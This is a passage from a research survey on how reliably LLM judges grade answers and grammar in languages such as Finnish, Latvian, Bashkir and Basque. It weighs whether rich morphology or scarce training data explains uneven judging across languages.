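Judging whether a fact is right takes less knowledge of grammar than judging whether the language is good. Someone who has never learned which Finnish words take *-seen* can still tell from a sentence that Liisa went to Thailand, but can't judge whether its Finnish is correct. The exception is a question whose answer depends on the word ending.

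### Matching answers in Latvian and Lithuanian

*Evaluating LLM Judgment on Latvian and Lithuanian Short Answer Matching* (Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the factual task. Both languages are fusional, with several noun cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers from Wikipedia articles, 502 pairs in Latvian and 690 in Lithuanian. Although the title calls the answers short, they are mostly full sentences, averaging 24 words in Latvian and 29 in Lithuanian.

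GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model then rewrote each reference answer. Some rewrites kept the answer correct by using synonyms, adding related names or background, or turning the sentence into an exclamation. Others kept most of the words but made the answer wrong, either by changing a detail such as a date, name or place, or by swapping a key term for a related one, such as "President" for "Parliament". Native speakers checked a sample, and the researchers dropped rewriting methods that produced too many bad examples. This left 3,012 Latvian and 4,830 Lithuanian answers to grade.

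Seven open models judged whether an answer matched the reference, replying "True" or "False". The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the prompt contained no worked examples. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Latvian, synonyms (should pass) | Latvian, changed detail (should fail) | Lithuanian, synonyms (should pass) | Lithuanian, changed detail (should fail) |
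|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 93 | 95 | 94 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 100 | 92 | 30 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 100 | 84 | 100 |

The two large judges and the small Qwen model made almost no mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B rejected every wrong answer, but it also rejected 17% of the correct Latvian answers with synonyms and 31% of those with added names. Mistral 7B accepted 6% or 7% of the wrong answers in each language. EuroLLM 9B usually didn't give a usable verdict. In Latvian, the grading program couldn't find a "True" or "False" in 2,845 of the model's 3,012 replies.

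Worked examples in the prompt helped some judges and harmed others. They cut Llama 3.1 8B's false rejections in Latvian to 3% or 4%, but raised Mistral 7B's false acceptances in Lithuanian to 22–24%. A developer who switches judges therefore can't assume the old prompt will still work.

The result for Mistral Nemo in Lithuanian is doubtful. Kostiuk and colleagues also report an overall F1 score of 0.96 for it, which is impossible if it accepted as many wrong answers as the detailed figures indicate, so either the score or the detailed figures must contain an error.

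The judges may have earned their near-perfect scores without understanding word endings. In most of the wrong answers a date, a name or a key term had changed, and a judge could find the change by comparing the answer with the reference word by word. No rule changed only the endings, so the study had no pairs like Lithuanian "Jonas matė Petrą" ("Jonas saw Petras") and "Joną matė Petras" ("Petras saw Jonas"), which would have tested whether the judges could read cases. The study also has no English version, so we can't tell whether the small judges' errors had anything to do with Latvian or Lithuanian.

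Answers from real students or models are harder to grade than these rewrites. Kostiuk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 marked Finnish students' answers. The models gave higher marks than the human marker, and agreement was only 0.44 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Those models are old, but the much newer GPT-5 also made mistakes in the check by Iranmanesh and colleagues, rejecting some correct Persian answers.

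### Finding grammatical errors in 30 languages

The *Thaimaaseen* mistake comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark that tests the other task, judging the language itself. It tested 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, in 30 languages. Many of the models can run with or without a reasoning step, which made 82 configurations in total. Each model saw one sentence at a time and had to say whether it contained any grammar or spelling problems.

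Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences, about half with an error and half without. In languages other than English, they focused on features that English lacks, such as the choice of case after a Czech verb or the marking of subjects and objects in Basque. They tested each sentence on five models and could submit it only if at least two misjudged it. The other two linguists then reviewed it, and either could veto it. From the remaining sentences in each language, Burkert and colleagues kept the 50 hardest with an error and the 50 hardest without one.

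The models' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC). MCC is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts, calculated from four counts: errors caught (TP), correct sentences passed (TN), correct sentences flagged (FP) and errors missed (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. A judge that always gives the same verdict also scores 0, by convention. A negative score means the judge is wrong more often than one that guesses.

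Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models, caught 78% of the errors and passed 58% of the correct sentences. In a set of 100 sentences, half of them with errors, it would catch 39 errors, miss 11, pass 29 correct sentences and wrongly flag 21. Those counts give a Matthews correlation coefficient of (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or about 0.37. The published score is 0.36 because Burkert and colleagues calculated the coefficient for each language and averaged the results. Claude Fable 5 also scored 0.36. The median model scored −0.02, and 29 of the 53 models scored zero or below even in their best configuration.

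Overall, the models leaned towards accepting sentences. They flagged 45% of them although half contained errors, and they missed about 1.2 errors for every correct sentence they flagged. Burkert and colleagues suggest that native speakers often make many of these errors, so the errors appear in the models' training text and the models treat them as normal.

The two best models lean the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22% of the errors but wrongly flagged 42% of the correct sentences, and Claude Fable 5 missed 28% and flagged 38%. As judges of sentences like these, they would mark down a correct sentence more often than they would overlook an error.

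The choice of sentences may also have exaggerated the other models' lean toward accepting text. A disproportionate share of the sentences that four or five of the trial models misjudged contained errors, which makes misses more likely. Burkert and colleagues reply that the linguists had more trouble finding correct sentences that models would flag, so the models must already accept text more readily. This supports the direction of the lean, but the ratio of 1.2 to 1 may not hold for other text.

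The scores for four inflected languages and English are below, with each model's average over all 30 languages:

| Model | Finnish | Czech | Basque | Korean | English | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
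| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −0.37 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.16 |

Only scores within a column can be compared, because each language has its own sentences and they aren't equally difficult. The results therefore don't show that Finnish is the hardest of the four, or that GPT-5.5 knows Czech better than English, though it scored much higher in Czech. With 100 sentences, each score could be off by nearly 0.2 in either direction. In Finnish, chance could easily explain the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, but not the gap between either of them and GPT-5.4.

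### How far the low scores apply to ordinary text

The linguists submitted only sentences that models had got wrong, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model is guessing on ordinary Finnish. Burkert and colleagues checked this by testing five configurations on 541 sentences by the same linguists that had fooled at most one of the five trial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.36 to 0.94, GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.90 and GPT-5.4's from −0.16 to 0.68. If misses and false alarms were equally common, 0.94 would mean about 97% of verdicts were right, and 0.68 about 84%.

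These higher scores are probably inflated. The second set leaves out every sentence that fooled two or more models, which makes it easier than an unselected sample, although Burkert and colleagues describe it as free of adversarial selection. Performance on real text should fall between the two results, depending on how often difficult cases occur. Language models writing Finnish may also make different mistakes from the ones linguists think of. And 541 sentences over 30 languages is about 18 per language, far too few to estimate an error rate for Finnish or Basque.

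Verdicts on the hard sentences can also be unstable. When a model judged the same 100 sentences three times at its default settings, which involve some randomness, the best and worst runs in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy. Chance variation between samples of that size would explain a difference of only about 10 points. A developer who asks a judge about the same borderline sentence twice may get opposite verdicts.

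Reasoning before the verdict helped most models. GPT-5.4's score rose from −0.16 to 0.07 with high reasoning effort, but Mistral Small 4's fell by 0.28 and Grok 4.20's by 0.23. Both of those models translated better with reasoning, so reasoning hadn't damaged their general knowledge of the languages.

A low score on this test is also weak evidence of poor performance on the factual task, since many of the errors leave the facts intact. In a Czech example, the writer says "we must avoid these unnecessary mistakes" but puts the word for "mistakes" in the dative instead of the genitive. Three of the five trial models accepted the sentence, which would have been right if they had been grading what the writer wants to avoid.

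### Meaning that survives translation

The second task in M-GATE tests whether models can convey meaning in the same languages. Each model translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, translates its own translations back into English. Three small LLM judges compare the results with the original sentences and rate how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 1 to 5. Burkert and colleagues chose this method so that no judge would have to read Khmer or Basque, because earlier research had found that judges' verdicts were inconsistent between languages.

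On the 50 hardest sentences, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scored highest, with 0.82 after marks were rescaled to 0–1, although it had scored only 0.18 on grammar. Across all configurations, the correlation between the two tasks was 0.56. Conveying meaning and detecting errors therefore seem to be related but separate abilities, as one would expect if a model can still judge facts when it knows the grammar poorly. The evidence is indirect, though, because a model that reads back its own translation never has to deal with someone else's faulty endings, and a mistake in the translation may cancel one in the back-translation.

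Languages' average scores follow the amount of training text much more closely than the type of grammar. The correlation between a language's average score and the logarithm of its share of a large web collection was 0.86. Quechua, which builds long words from many suffixes, scored 0.30, and Fijian, whose nouns have no case endings, scored 0.29. Maltese has complex Semitic word formation and very little text on the web, yet it scored about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues think this may be because Maltese is an official EU language and so has a supply of translated documents.

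Models most often lost information about who did what. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" might become "the concerns were dismissed". This happened in languages of every kind, mostly in passages about two people of the same sex, where only context showed which person a pronoun referred to, so misread case endings are not the main reason.

To check the three judges, Burkert and colleagues had three linguists mark 300 of the results. The judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' average scores at 0.78, and the correlation was about the same whether the sentences had passed through high-resource or low-resource languages. That is good agreement, but the judges were comparing one English sentence with another, so it doesn't show that they could grade an answer in Finnish.

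Even this arrangement may favor some languages over others. The judges' marks were 0.29 points below the linguists' for the best-resourced group of languages and 0.35 below for the middle group, but equal to them for the worst-resourced group. Burkert and colleagues point out that a constant offset doesn't affect the ranking of models, but this offset varies by group, so it distorts comparisons between languages. It makes models look about a third of a point better in the worst-resourced languages, relative to the others, than they should.

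### Marking Bashkir

Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, agglutinative like Turkish but with far less text online. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, trained six models to write Bashkir and compared human and LLM marks for the output. Three native speakers marked 100 texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of language. Three open LLM judges, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, used the same criteria.

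The correlation between the two sets was 0.462 for grammar and 0.334 for coherence. For correctness of language it was 0.162, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 100 texts. Disagreement among the native speakers can't explain the weak correlation, because their agreement on correctness of language (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, as high as for grammar.

The average marks for each model show where the judges went wrong:

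| Model | Grammar, native speakers | Grammar, judges | Language, native speakers | Language, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.94 | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.12 | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.58 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.81 | 2.75 | 3.04 | 2.36 |
| DistilGPT2 | 1.48 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.56 |
| GPT-2 base | 1.39 | 2.37 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.16 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 2.16 |

The LLM judges ranked the models' grammar in almost the same order as native speakers did. They agreed with the native speakers about the best model but scored the worst one nearly a full point too high, which narrowed the gap between the two from 1.78 points to 0.76. Most models in M-GATE showed the same leniency towards bad text. A developer who saw only the judges' scores would think Mistral-7B's grammar was practically as good as YandexGPT's, but native speakers found it clearly worse.

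For correctness of language, the judges gave their highest mark to GPT-2 base, which the native speakers placed second from last. These texts should not have been hard to tell apart, because Arabov and Khaybullina found in a separate measurement that only about half of GPT-2 base's output was in Bashkir.

The judges still disagreed with native speakers when asked to choose the better of two texts. Mistral-7B won 53% of its comparisons and YandexGPT won 44%, but native speakers preferred YandexGPT. Arabov and Khaybullina suspect that the judges favoured longer texts, but didn't control for length.

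Even the correlation of 0.462 may overstate how well the judges mark individual texts. The six models differ greatly in quality, and a judge can get a fair correlation just by telling fluent models from broken ones. The judges also marked morphology separately, but the native speakers didn't, so we can't tell how well the judges assess Bashkir endings. Much larger judges would probably do better, but the study didn't test any.

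Scarce data is at least as likely as agglutination to explain these results. Arabov and Khaybullina counted how many pieces various tokenisers cut each word into. The averages ranged from 3.00 to 3.75 pieces in Turkish and from 2.92 to 7.80 in Bashkir. The two languages build words in much the same way, so the extra pieces must come mainly from a lack of Bashkir text in the data used to build the tokenisers. Testing the same three judges on Turkish texts of similar quality would show how much of their trouble with Bashkir persists in a similar language with more training text.

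## Whether an LLM judge applies the same standard in every language

A judge may agree well with people in both Turkish and English and still be stricter in one of them. To compare the standards directly, researchers give the judge the same content in several languages. If an answer passes in English, a faithful translation should pass in Turkish. Some studies count how many verdicts change between languages, while others check whether the judge ranks a set of models in the same order.

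This test doesn't require human marks, so it suits languages where raters are hard to find. But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong, as it would be if it passed every answer in every language.

### Changed verdicts and unequal standards

A judge can often change its verdict between languages without being biased against any of them. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 correct answers in English and in Finnish translation. Judge A rejects ten answers in each language, but never the same answer in both. Judge B rejects five in English and the same five plus another 15 in Finnish.

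| | Passed in English | Passed in Finnish | Same verdict in both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 90 | 80 | −0.11 |
| Judge B | 95 | 80 | 85 | 0.35 |

Judge B scores better than Judge A on both measures of consistency, yet it makes the model seem 15 points worse in Finnish. Judge A is erratic but gives the model the same score in both languages. Researchers need the pass rate in each language as well as kappa to detect grader bias between languages.

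### Five judges and 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) is the best-known consistency test. It used five datasets with parallel versions in different languages, 25 languages in all, covering reading comprehension, school mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use. Each judge received its instructions in English and either marked answers as correct or incorrect or graded them from 1 to 5.

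Fu and Liu gave the judges the datasets' own reference answers to grade, so every answer should have passed. They treated a judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater, then calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but the figures in their main table average 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, with an average of 0.34 for verdicts.

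These values sound alarming, but kappa is a poor guide when nearly all answers pass. For verdicts, the share of answers on which two languages agree can be recovered from kappa and the share of answers passed, *p*:

agreement = 1 − (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

Applied to some of the published results, the formula gives:

| Judge and task | Answers passed (%) | Kappa | Agreement between two languages (%) |
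|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, reading comprehension | 92.0 | 0.37 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6 | 0.54 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3, reading comprehension | 79.0 | 0.07 | 69 |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6 | 0.15 | 58 |

Kappa can be low even when a judge's verdicts often agree across languages. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 was the highest in the study, but its verdicts on summaries differed between languages far more often than GPT-3.5's verdicts on reading comprehension, where kappa was only 0.14. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports the same problem when judges marked reference answers, with kappa falling towards zero despite substantial raw agreement. Llama, however, was inconsistent even in raw agreement. Its verdicts on translations matched between two languages only 58% of the time,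 when about 50% would have matched by chance.

The study used only reference answers, so it can reveal false rejections but not false acceptances. A judge that overlooked every wrong case ending could still have done very well. Fu and Liu explain that wrong answers are hard to obtain in parallel versions across languages.

Fu and Liu's study included Turkish, Czech, Russian and Greek, but not Finnish, Hungarian or Estonian. When they compared each language's verdicts with the English ones, Spanish and German had kappas between 0.30 and 0.61 on reading comprehension. The lowest figure they mention is 0.002, for Llama's verdicts in Telugu on mathematics. Telugu is agglutinative, but it also has far less text online than Spanish or German, and Fu and Liu attribute the low agreement to that.

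Neither multilingual training nor size reliably made a judge more consistent. Fu and Liu also tried a majority vote of the three judges with downloadable weights. The vote was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten tests, but it beat the best in only two. Voting is therefore mainly useful to developers who don't know which judge to choose.

### Changed verdicts without inflection

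Chinese is a useful comparison because it has plenty of training text and almost no inflection. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 English items, each with an instruction and two answers, one of them objectively better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the items into Chinese, with instructions to preserve all mistakes, and four judges judged which answer was better in each language.

Verdicts differed between English and Chinese in 11.1% to 14.4% of cases, and all four judges were less accurate in Chinese. Counting ties as half correct, DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped from 90.5% to 87.8% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 78.8% to 72.8%. Neither rich morphology nor scarce data easily explains this. The translations may have made some items harder by blurring the difference between the two answers, but most of the changes remained after 19 suspicious items were excluded.

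Many of the changed verdicts probably had little to do with language. When Yin kept the text in English and only swapped the order of the two answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 13.6% of its verdicts and DeepSeek changed 9.3%. Switching to Chinese changed 14.2% and 11.1%, respectively. Studies that report changed verdicts between languages should therefore also report how many change within one language, which few of them do.

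Yin also asked the judges to compare the better English answer with its Chinese translation. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and otherwise picked the Chinese version more often. So the judges were less accurate in Chinese but did not favour English text.

### Rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, three related languages with rich morphology. The prompts drew on the same settings in each language, such as the customer's problem, the industry and the number of messages. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 conversations per model and language for grammar and readability (0 to 4) and for coherence and fluency (0 to 3).

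If the models are equally good in all three languages, the judge should rank them in the same order each time. Chung and Freienthal measured this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau measures how far two rankings agree on the order of each pair of models, and six models make 15 pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. Chung and Freienthal report values of at least 0.70 for grammar, readability and fluency, but for coherence they report −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges can compare grammar across these languages but do not assess coherence reliably.

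The average marks in the same paper tell a different story:

| Model | Coherence, Estonian | Coherence, Finnish | Coherence, Hungarian | Grammar, Estonian | Grammar, Finnish | Grammar, Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.39 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
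| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 1.63 | 2.32 | 2.36 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 | 1.61 | 2.22 | 2.23 |

The coherence rankings are nearly the same in all three languages. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are always the top two, and Command R and Llama 3.1 8B are always the bottom two. Tau, calculated from these averages, is 0.87 between Estonian and Finnish and 0.80 for the other two pairs of languages.

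In the paper's appendix, the tau values are different again, at −0.14 between Estonian and Hungarian (margin of error −0.67 to 0.29) and +0.28 between Finnish and Hungarian, a pair the appendix describes as stable. The appendix also counts five pairs of models whose order reverses between Estonian and Hungarian, while the averages show only one. Some part of the calculation must have used different data or contained an error. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that coherence rankings change between languages.

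Even if a tau near zero were correct, it would be hard to interpret. The top three models scored at least 2.89 out of 3, and the gap between the best two was never more than 0.02, which is far too small to rank them from 100 conversations. With only six models, a few swaps in rank between closely scored models can change tau a lot.

Conversations generated with identical settings may also differ in quality between languages. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, may write less coherent Estonian than Finnish. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't rule out such differences, but argue that the content was comparable because a similarity score stayed between 0.89 and 0.94 in every language. That score measures how much a model's conversations in one language resemble each other, and doesn't compare the languages.

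The judge's rankings did change on another measure, which tested whether it could infer the settings used to generate a conversation, such as whether the support agent was junior or senior. Llama 3.3 70B's conversations ranked fourth of six in Estonian and first in Finnish. However, a model that ignores the instruction to write a junior agent produces the same result as a judge that fails to recognise one. Five other judges did about equally well on the Finnish conversations, which suggests that the conversations themselves caused most of the difficulty.

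The grammar rankings could be stable even if the judge applied different standards across languages, because a penalty that falls equally on all models doesn't change their order. Every model got its lowest grammar mark in Estonian. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.61 there, 2.22 in Finnish and 2.23 in Hungarian, compared with 3.96 in English. The models' Estonian may have been worse, or the judge may have marked it more harshly.

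Human ratings could settle whether the judge applies the same standard in every language, but Chung and Freienthal collected them only for 100 Estonian conversations. The three native speakers found 84% of these coherent but often unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English. Their comments suggest that at least part of the gap with English is real, but can't show whether the judge was harsher in Estonian than in Finnish. The speakers also agreed only modestly with one another, with a kappa of 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency.

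### How much depends on the judge, the prompt and the language

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro ran a much larger test, with 27 languages, four judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) and nine ways of writing the prompt. Some prompts included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, and others were written in the language of the answer. The judges produced 1.07 million marks from 1 to 5. Except in one translation dataset, nearly all the marks were for reference answers.

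Mehrabi and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in marks was associated with each factor. The first column includes the dataset with machine translations of varying quality, but the translation column does not.

| Factor | All tasks (%) | Translation (%) | Summaries (%) | Questions (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7 | 4.8 | 43.8 | 25.1 | 22.2 |
| Prompt | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
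| Combination of judge and prompt | 5.6 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 29.7 |
| Language | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The amount of text available in a language, grouped into four levels, accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in marks across all tasks. On this evidence, the choice of judge matters far more than the language. When the dataset of machine translations is included, language accounts for 32.5% of the variation in translation marks, but some of those translations really were worse than others.

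Given the spread of the marks, 3% means that a language's average typically differs from the overall average by 0.1 to 0.15 points, which is enough to reorder models with close scores. The judge's large share does no harm if each judge is equally strict in every language, but the table has no row showing whether this is so.

Translating a judge's instructions can shift its marks by very different amounts in different languages. Mehrabi and colleagues replaced English instructions with instructions in the language of the answer, and kept the answers the same. The next table gives the change in the average mark.

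| Language | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Xhosa | −0.12 | +0.94 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Zulu | −0.06 | +0.71 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

A developer might translate the prompt to treat all languages fairly. With Aya as the judge, this would lower marks for Yoruba by more than two points and slightly raise marks for Spanish. Poor translation may cause some of the drop, since native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts. Gemma's gains also partly reflect its unusually low marks under the English prompt. Those marks averaged 2.29 out of 5 on questions whose reference answers should have scored close to 5.

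Other judges' scores change much less. When Chung and Freienthal gave GPT-5 mini its instructions in Estonian, no model's average changed by more than 0.11 points. Whether translated instructions make grading fairer therefore depends on the judge.

### Comparisons with human marks

Unlike consistency tests, human marks can show which language's verdicts are right, but few studies have collected them in enough languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that have. In a study of Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, LLM judges agreed with people less when marking answers one at a time than when choosing the better of two, particularly in Bengali and Odia.

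Comparisons between languages usually rely on marks for single answers. A judge needs a fixed standard to decide whether an Odia answer deserves the same mark as an English one, but not to choose the better of two Odia answers, since both are in the same language.

Hada and colleagues, also covered in the review, tested GPT-4 in nine languages. It tended to give high marks where human raters disagreed with each other, especially in languages with little text or a non-Latin script. This would make models look better in those languages than they are. The finding matches M-GATE, where judges gave relatively high scores to the worst-resourced languages, but contrasts with Fu and Liu's test, where judges wrongly rejected answers. In languages they handle poorly, judges may reject some good answers and miss the faults in bad ones, so they don't appear to be uniformly harsh, and the net effect depends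 on how good the answers are.

*MM-Eval* is a benchmark for LLM judges, with five core sets of tasks in 18 languages and a further set in 122. It also checks whether judges score fairly across languages. It includes tasks written around difficulties specific to multilingual text, rather than only translations of English tasks. *MM-Eval* found that judges were unfair and inconsistent in languages with few resources, and that judges that excelled in English still had considerable room for improvement in other languages.

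However, *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences between English and German, none statistically significant, when four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked long answers to law exam questions from the University of Zurich. All four models' marks agreed closely with those of legal experts in both languages.

This shows that a judge with a carefully tuned prompt can work well outside English, but German is an easy test. It has four grammatical cases, far fewer than Finnish, and LLMs are trained on a great deal of German text. The main expert sample also had only 50 answers. If half were in each language, a correlation of 0.7 could reflect a true value from about 0.42 to 0.86, so the study could miss a substantial difference between the languages. The English and German questions came from different exams, so the study compares how well the judge agreed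 with experts in each language, not how it graded equivalent answers.

### Rich morphology or scarce data

Many morphologically rich languages also have little text online, so a judge's poor performance in one of them could be due to the morphology or the shortage of text. Researchers can separate the two causes by comparing languages that differ in only one of these respects, or by training the judge on more text in the same language.

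*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) took the second approach with Basque, an agglutinative language. Its main test, RECON, consists of 500 answers written by GPT-4o, each meant to earn a particular mark from 1 to 5. Professional translators corrected the machine-translated Spanish and Basque versions. The table shows the correlation between the judges' marks and the intended ones.

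| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to judge in all three languages | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Latxa 8B | 0.526 | 0.266 | 0.745 |
| Llama 70B | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.844 | 0.818 | 0.700 |

The small Llama model was a much worse judge in Basque than in Spanish, but training it to judge in all three languages nearly eliminated the gap. The larger Llama model did equally well in Spanish and Basque without this training. Both results suggest that the small model struggled mainly because it lacked experience with Basque, rather than because Basque has many suffixes.

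Latxa is a version of the small Llama that its developers trained further on Basque, and its correlation in Basque was almost twice the original's. This result is less certain because another table in the paper lists Latxa's correlation as 0.460 instead of 0.745. A larger Latxa model also produced the first draft of the Basque translations, which may have given the smaller one an advantage.

The marks in RECON also came from a model's attempt to write answers of a given quality, rather than from human raters. On FLASK, a benchmark of 2,000 answers with human marks, GPT-5.2's correlation with those marks was 0.684 in English, 0.577 in Spanish and 0.606 in Basque. It did slightly better in Basque, an agglutinative language, than in Spanish, which has far more text available. But the human raters marked the English originals, so errors in the machine translations could have lowered either the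 Spanish or the Basque figure.

The results for African languages in the table of translated prompts also don't follow morphology. Most Yoruba words are a single morpheme, while Zulu and Xhosa have long words made of many morphemes. Mehrabi and colleagues put all three languages in their lowest group for available text. Aya's marks fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba but hardly changed in Zulu and Xhosa. This is the opposite of what one would expect if long words were the main problem, though the comparison is inexact because the tasks weren't the same in all three languages.

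Results on M-GATE's translation task support the same conclusion, since models did much better in Maltese, which has complex word formation, than in Fijian, which has no case endings. The contrast between Bashkir and Turkish also supports it, because the two languages have similar word formation but tokenisers split their words very differently.

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) examined whether these languages are harder for models to learn. They first confirmed that models predict text less well in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones, which they take to include English. The gap remained in 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, even though the models' developers had matched the amount of training text across languages by token count.

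Poorly placed tokeniser cuts don't explain why language models perform worse in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones. Cutting words in the wrong places may make it harder for a model to learn what the suffixes mean, but when Arnett and Bergen checked 22 languages, the cuts matched a known morpheme boundary more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%).

A better explanation was that the same amount of data can contain less information in some languages than in others. Computers store a Latin letter as one byte but a Khmer character as three, and some languages also need more letters to express the same content. Arnett and Bergen then tested models whose developers had compensated by giving such languages proportionally more text. Across 154 languages, average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional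 ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Morphology may still have an effect, since the remaining difference ran in the expected direction. The models were also small and monolingual, and they predicted text instead of grading it. But the study removes the main reason to assume that a judge trained on enough text in both languages must be worse at Turkish than at Spanish.

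The kind of training data seems to matter as well as the amount. Aya's general multilingual training didn't make it a more consistent judge in Fu and Liu's test. *M-Prometheus* (2025), by contrast, describes judges that did well in more than 20 languages after training specifically on grading. Its developers found that examples written in each language helped but translated ones did not. However, Zubiaga and colleagues found that in Basque, M-Prometheus beat Prometheus 2, an older, mainly English judge, on RECON (0.689 against 0.588) but lost to it on FLASK (0.227 against 0.318).

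Scarce data is therefore the better-supported explanation for unequal judging in general. None of these studies isolated answers whose correctness depends on an ending, so the explanation for those is still open. A test could give the same judge "to Thailand" and "from Thailand" as answers to the same question in English, Finnish and a related language with less training data than Finnish, such as Northern Sámi. If the judge accepted the wrong direction more often in Finnish than in English, despite the ample Finnish text in its training, the likely cause would be morphology. If it made the mistake only in Northern Sámi, the likely cause would be a lack of data.

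## How grader errors change factuality comparisons

Whether a grader errs because of word endings or because of scarce data, its errors change a factuality score in the same way. Let *p* be the model's true accuracy, *s* the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The published score is then

observed accuracy = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

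The first product counts the correct answers that pass, and the second counts the wrong answers that pass. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| | *p* | *s* | *c* | Published score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 68.8 |
| Finnish, strict grader | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 56.9 |
| Finnish, lenient grader | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 68.2 |
| Finnish, very lenient grader | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 72.2 |

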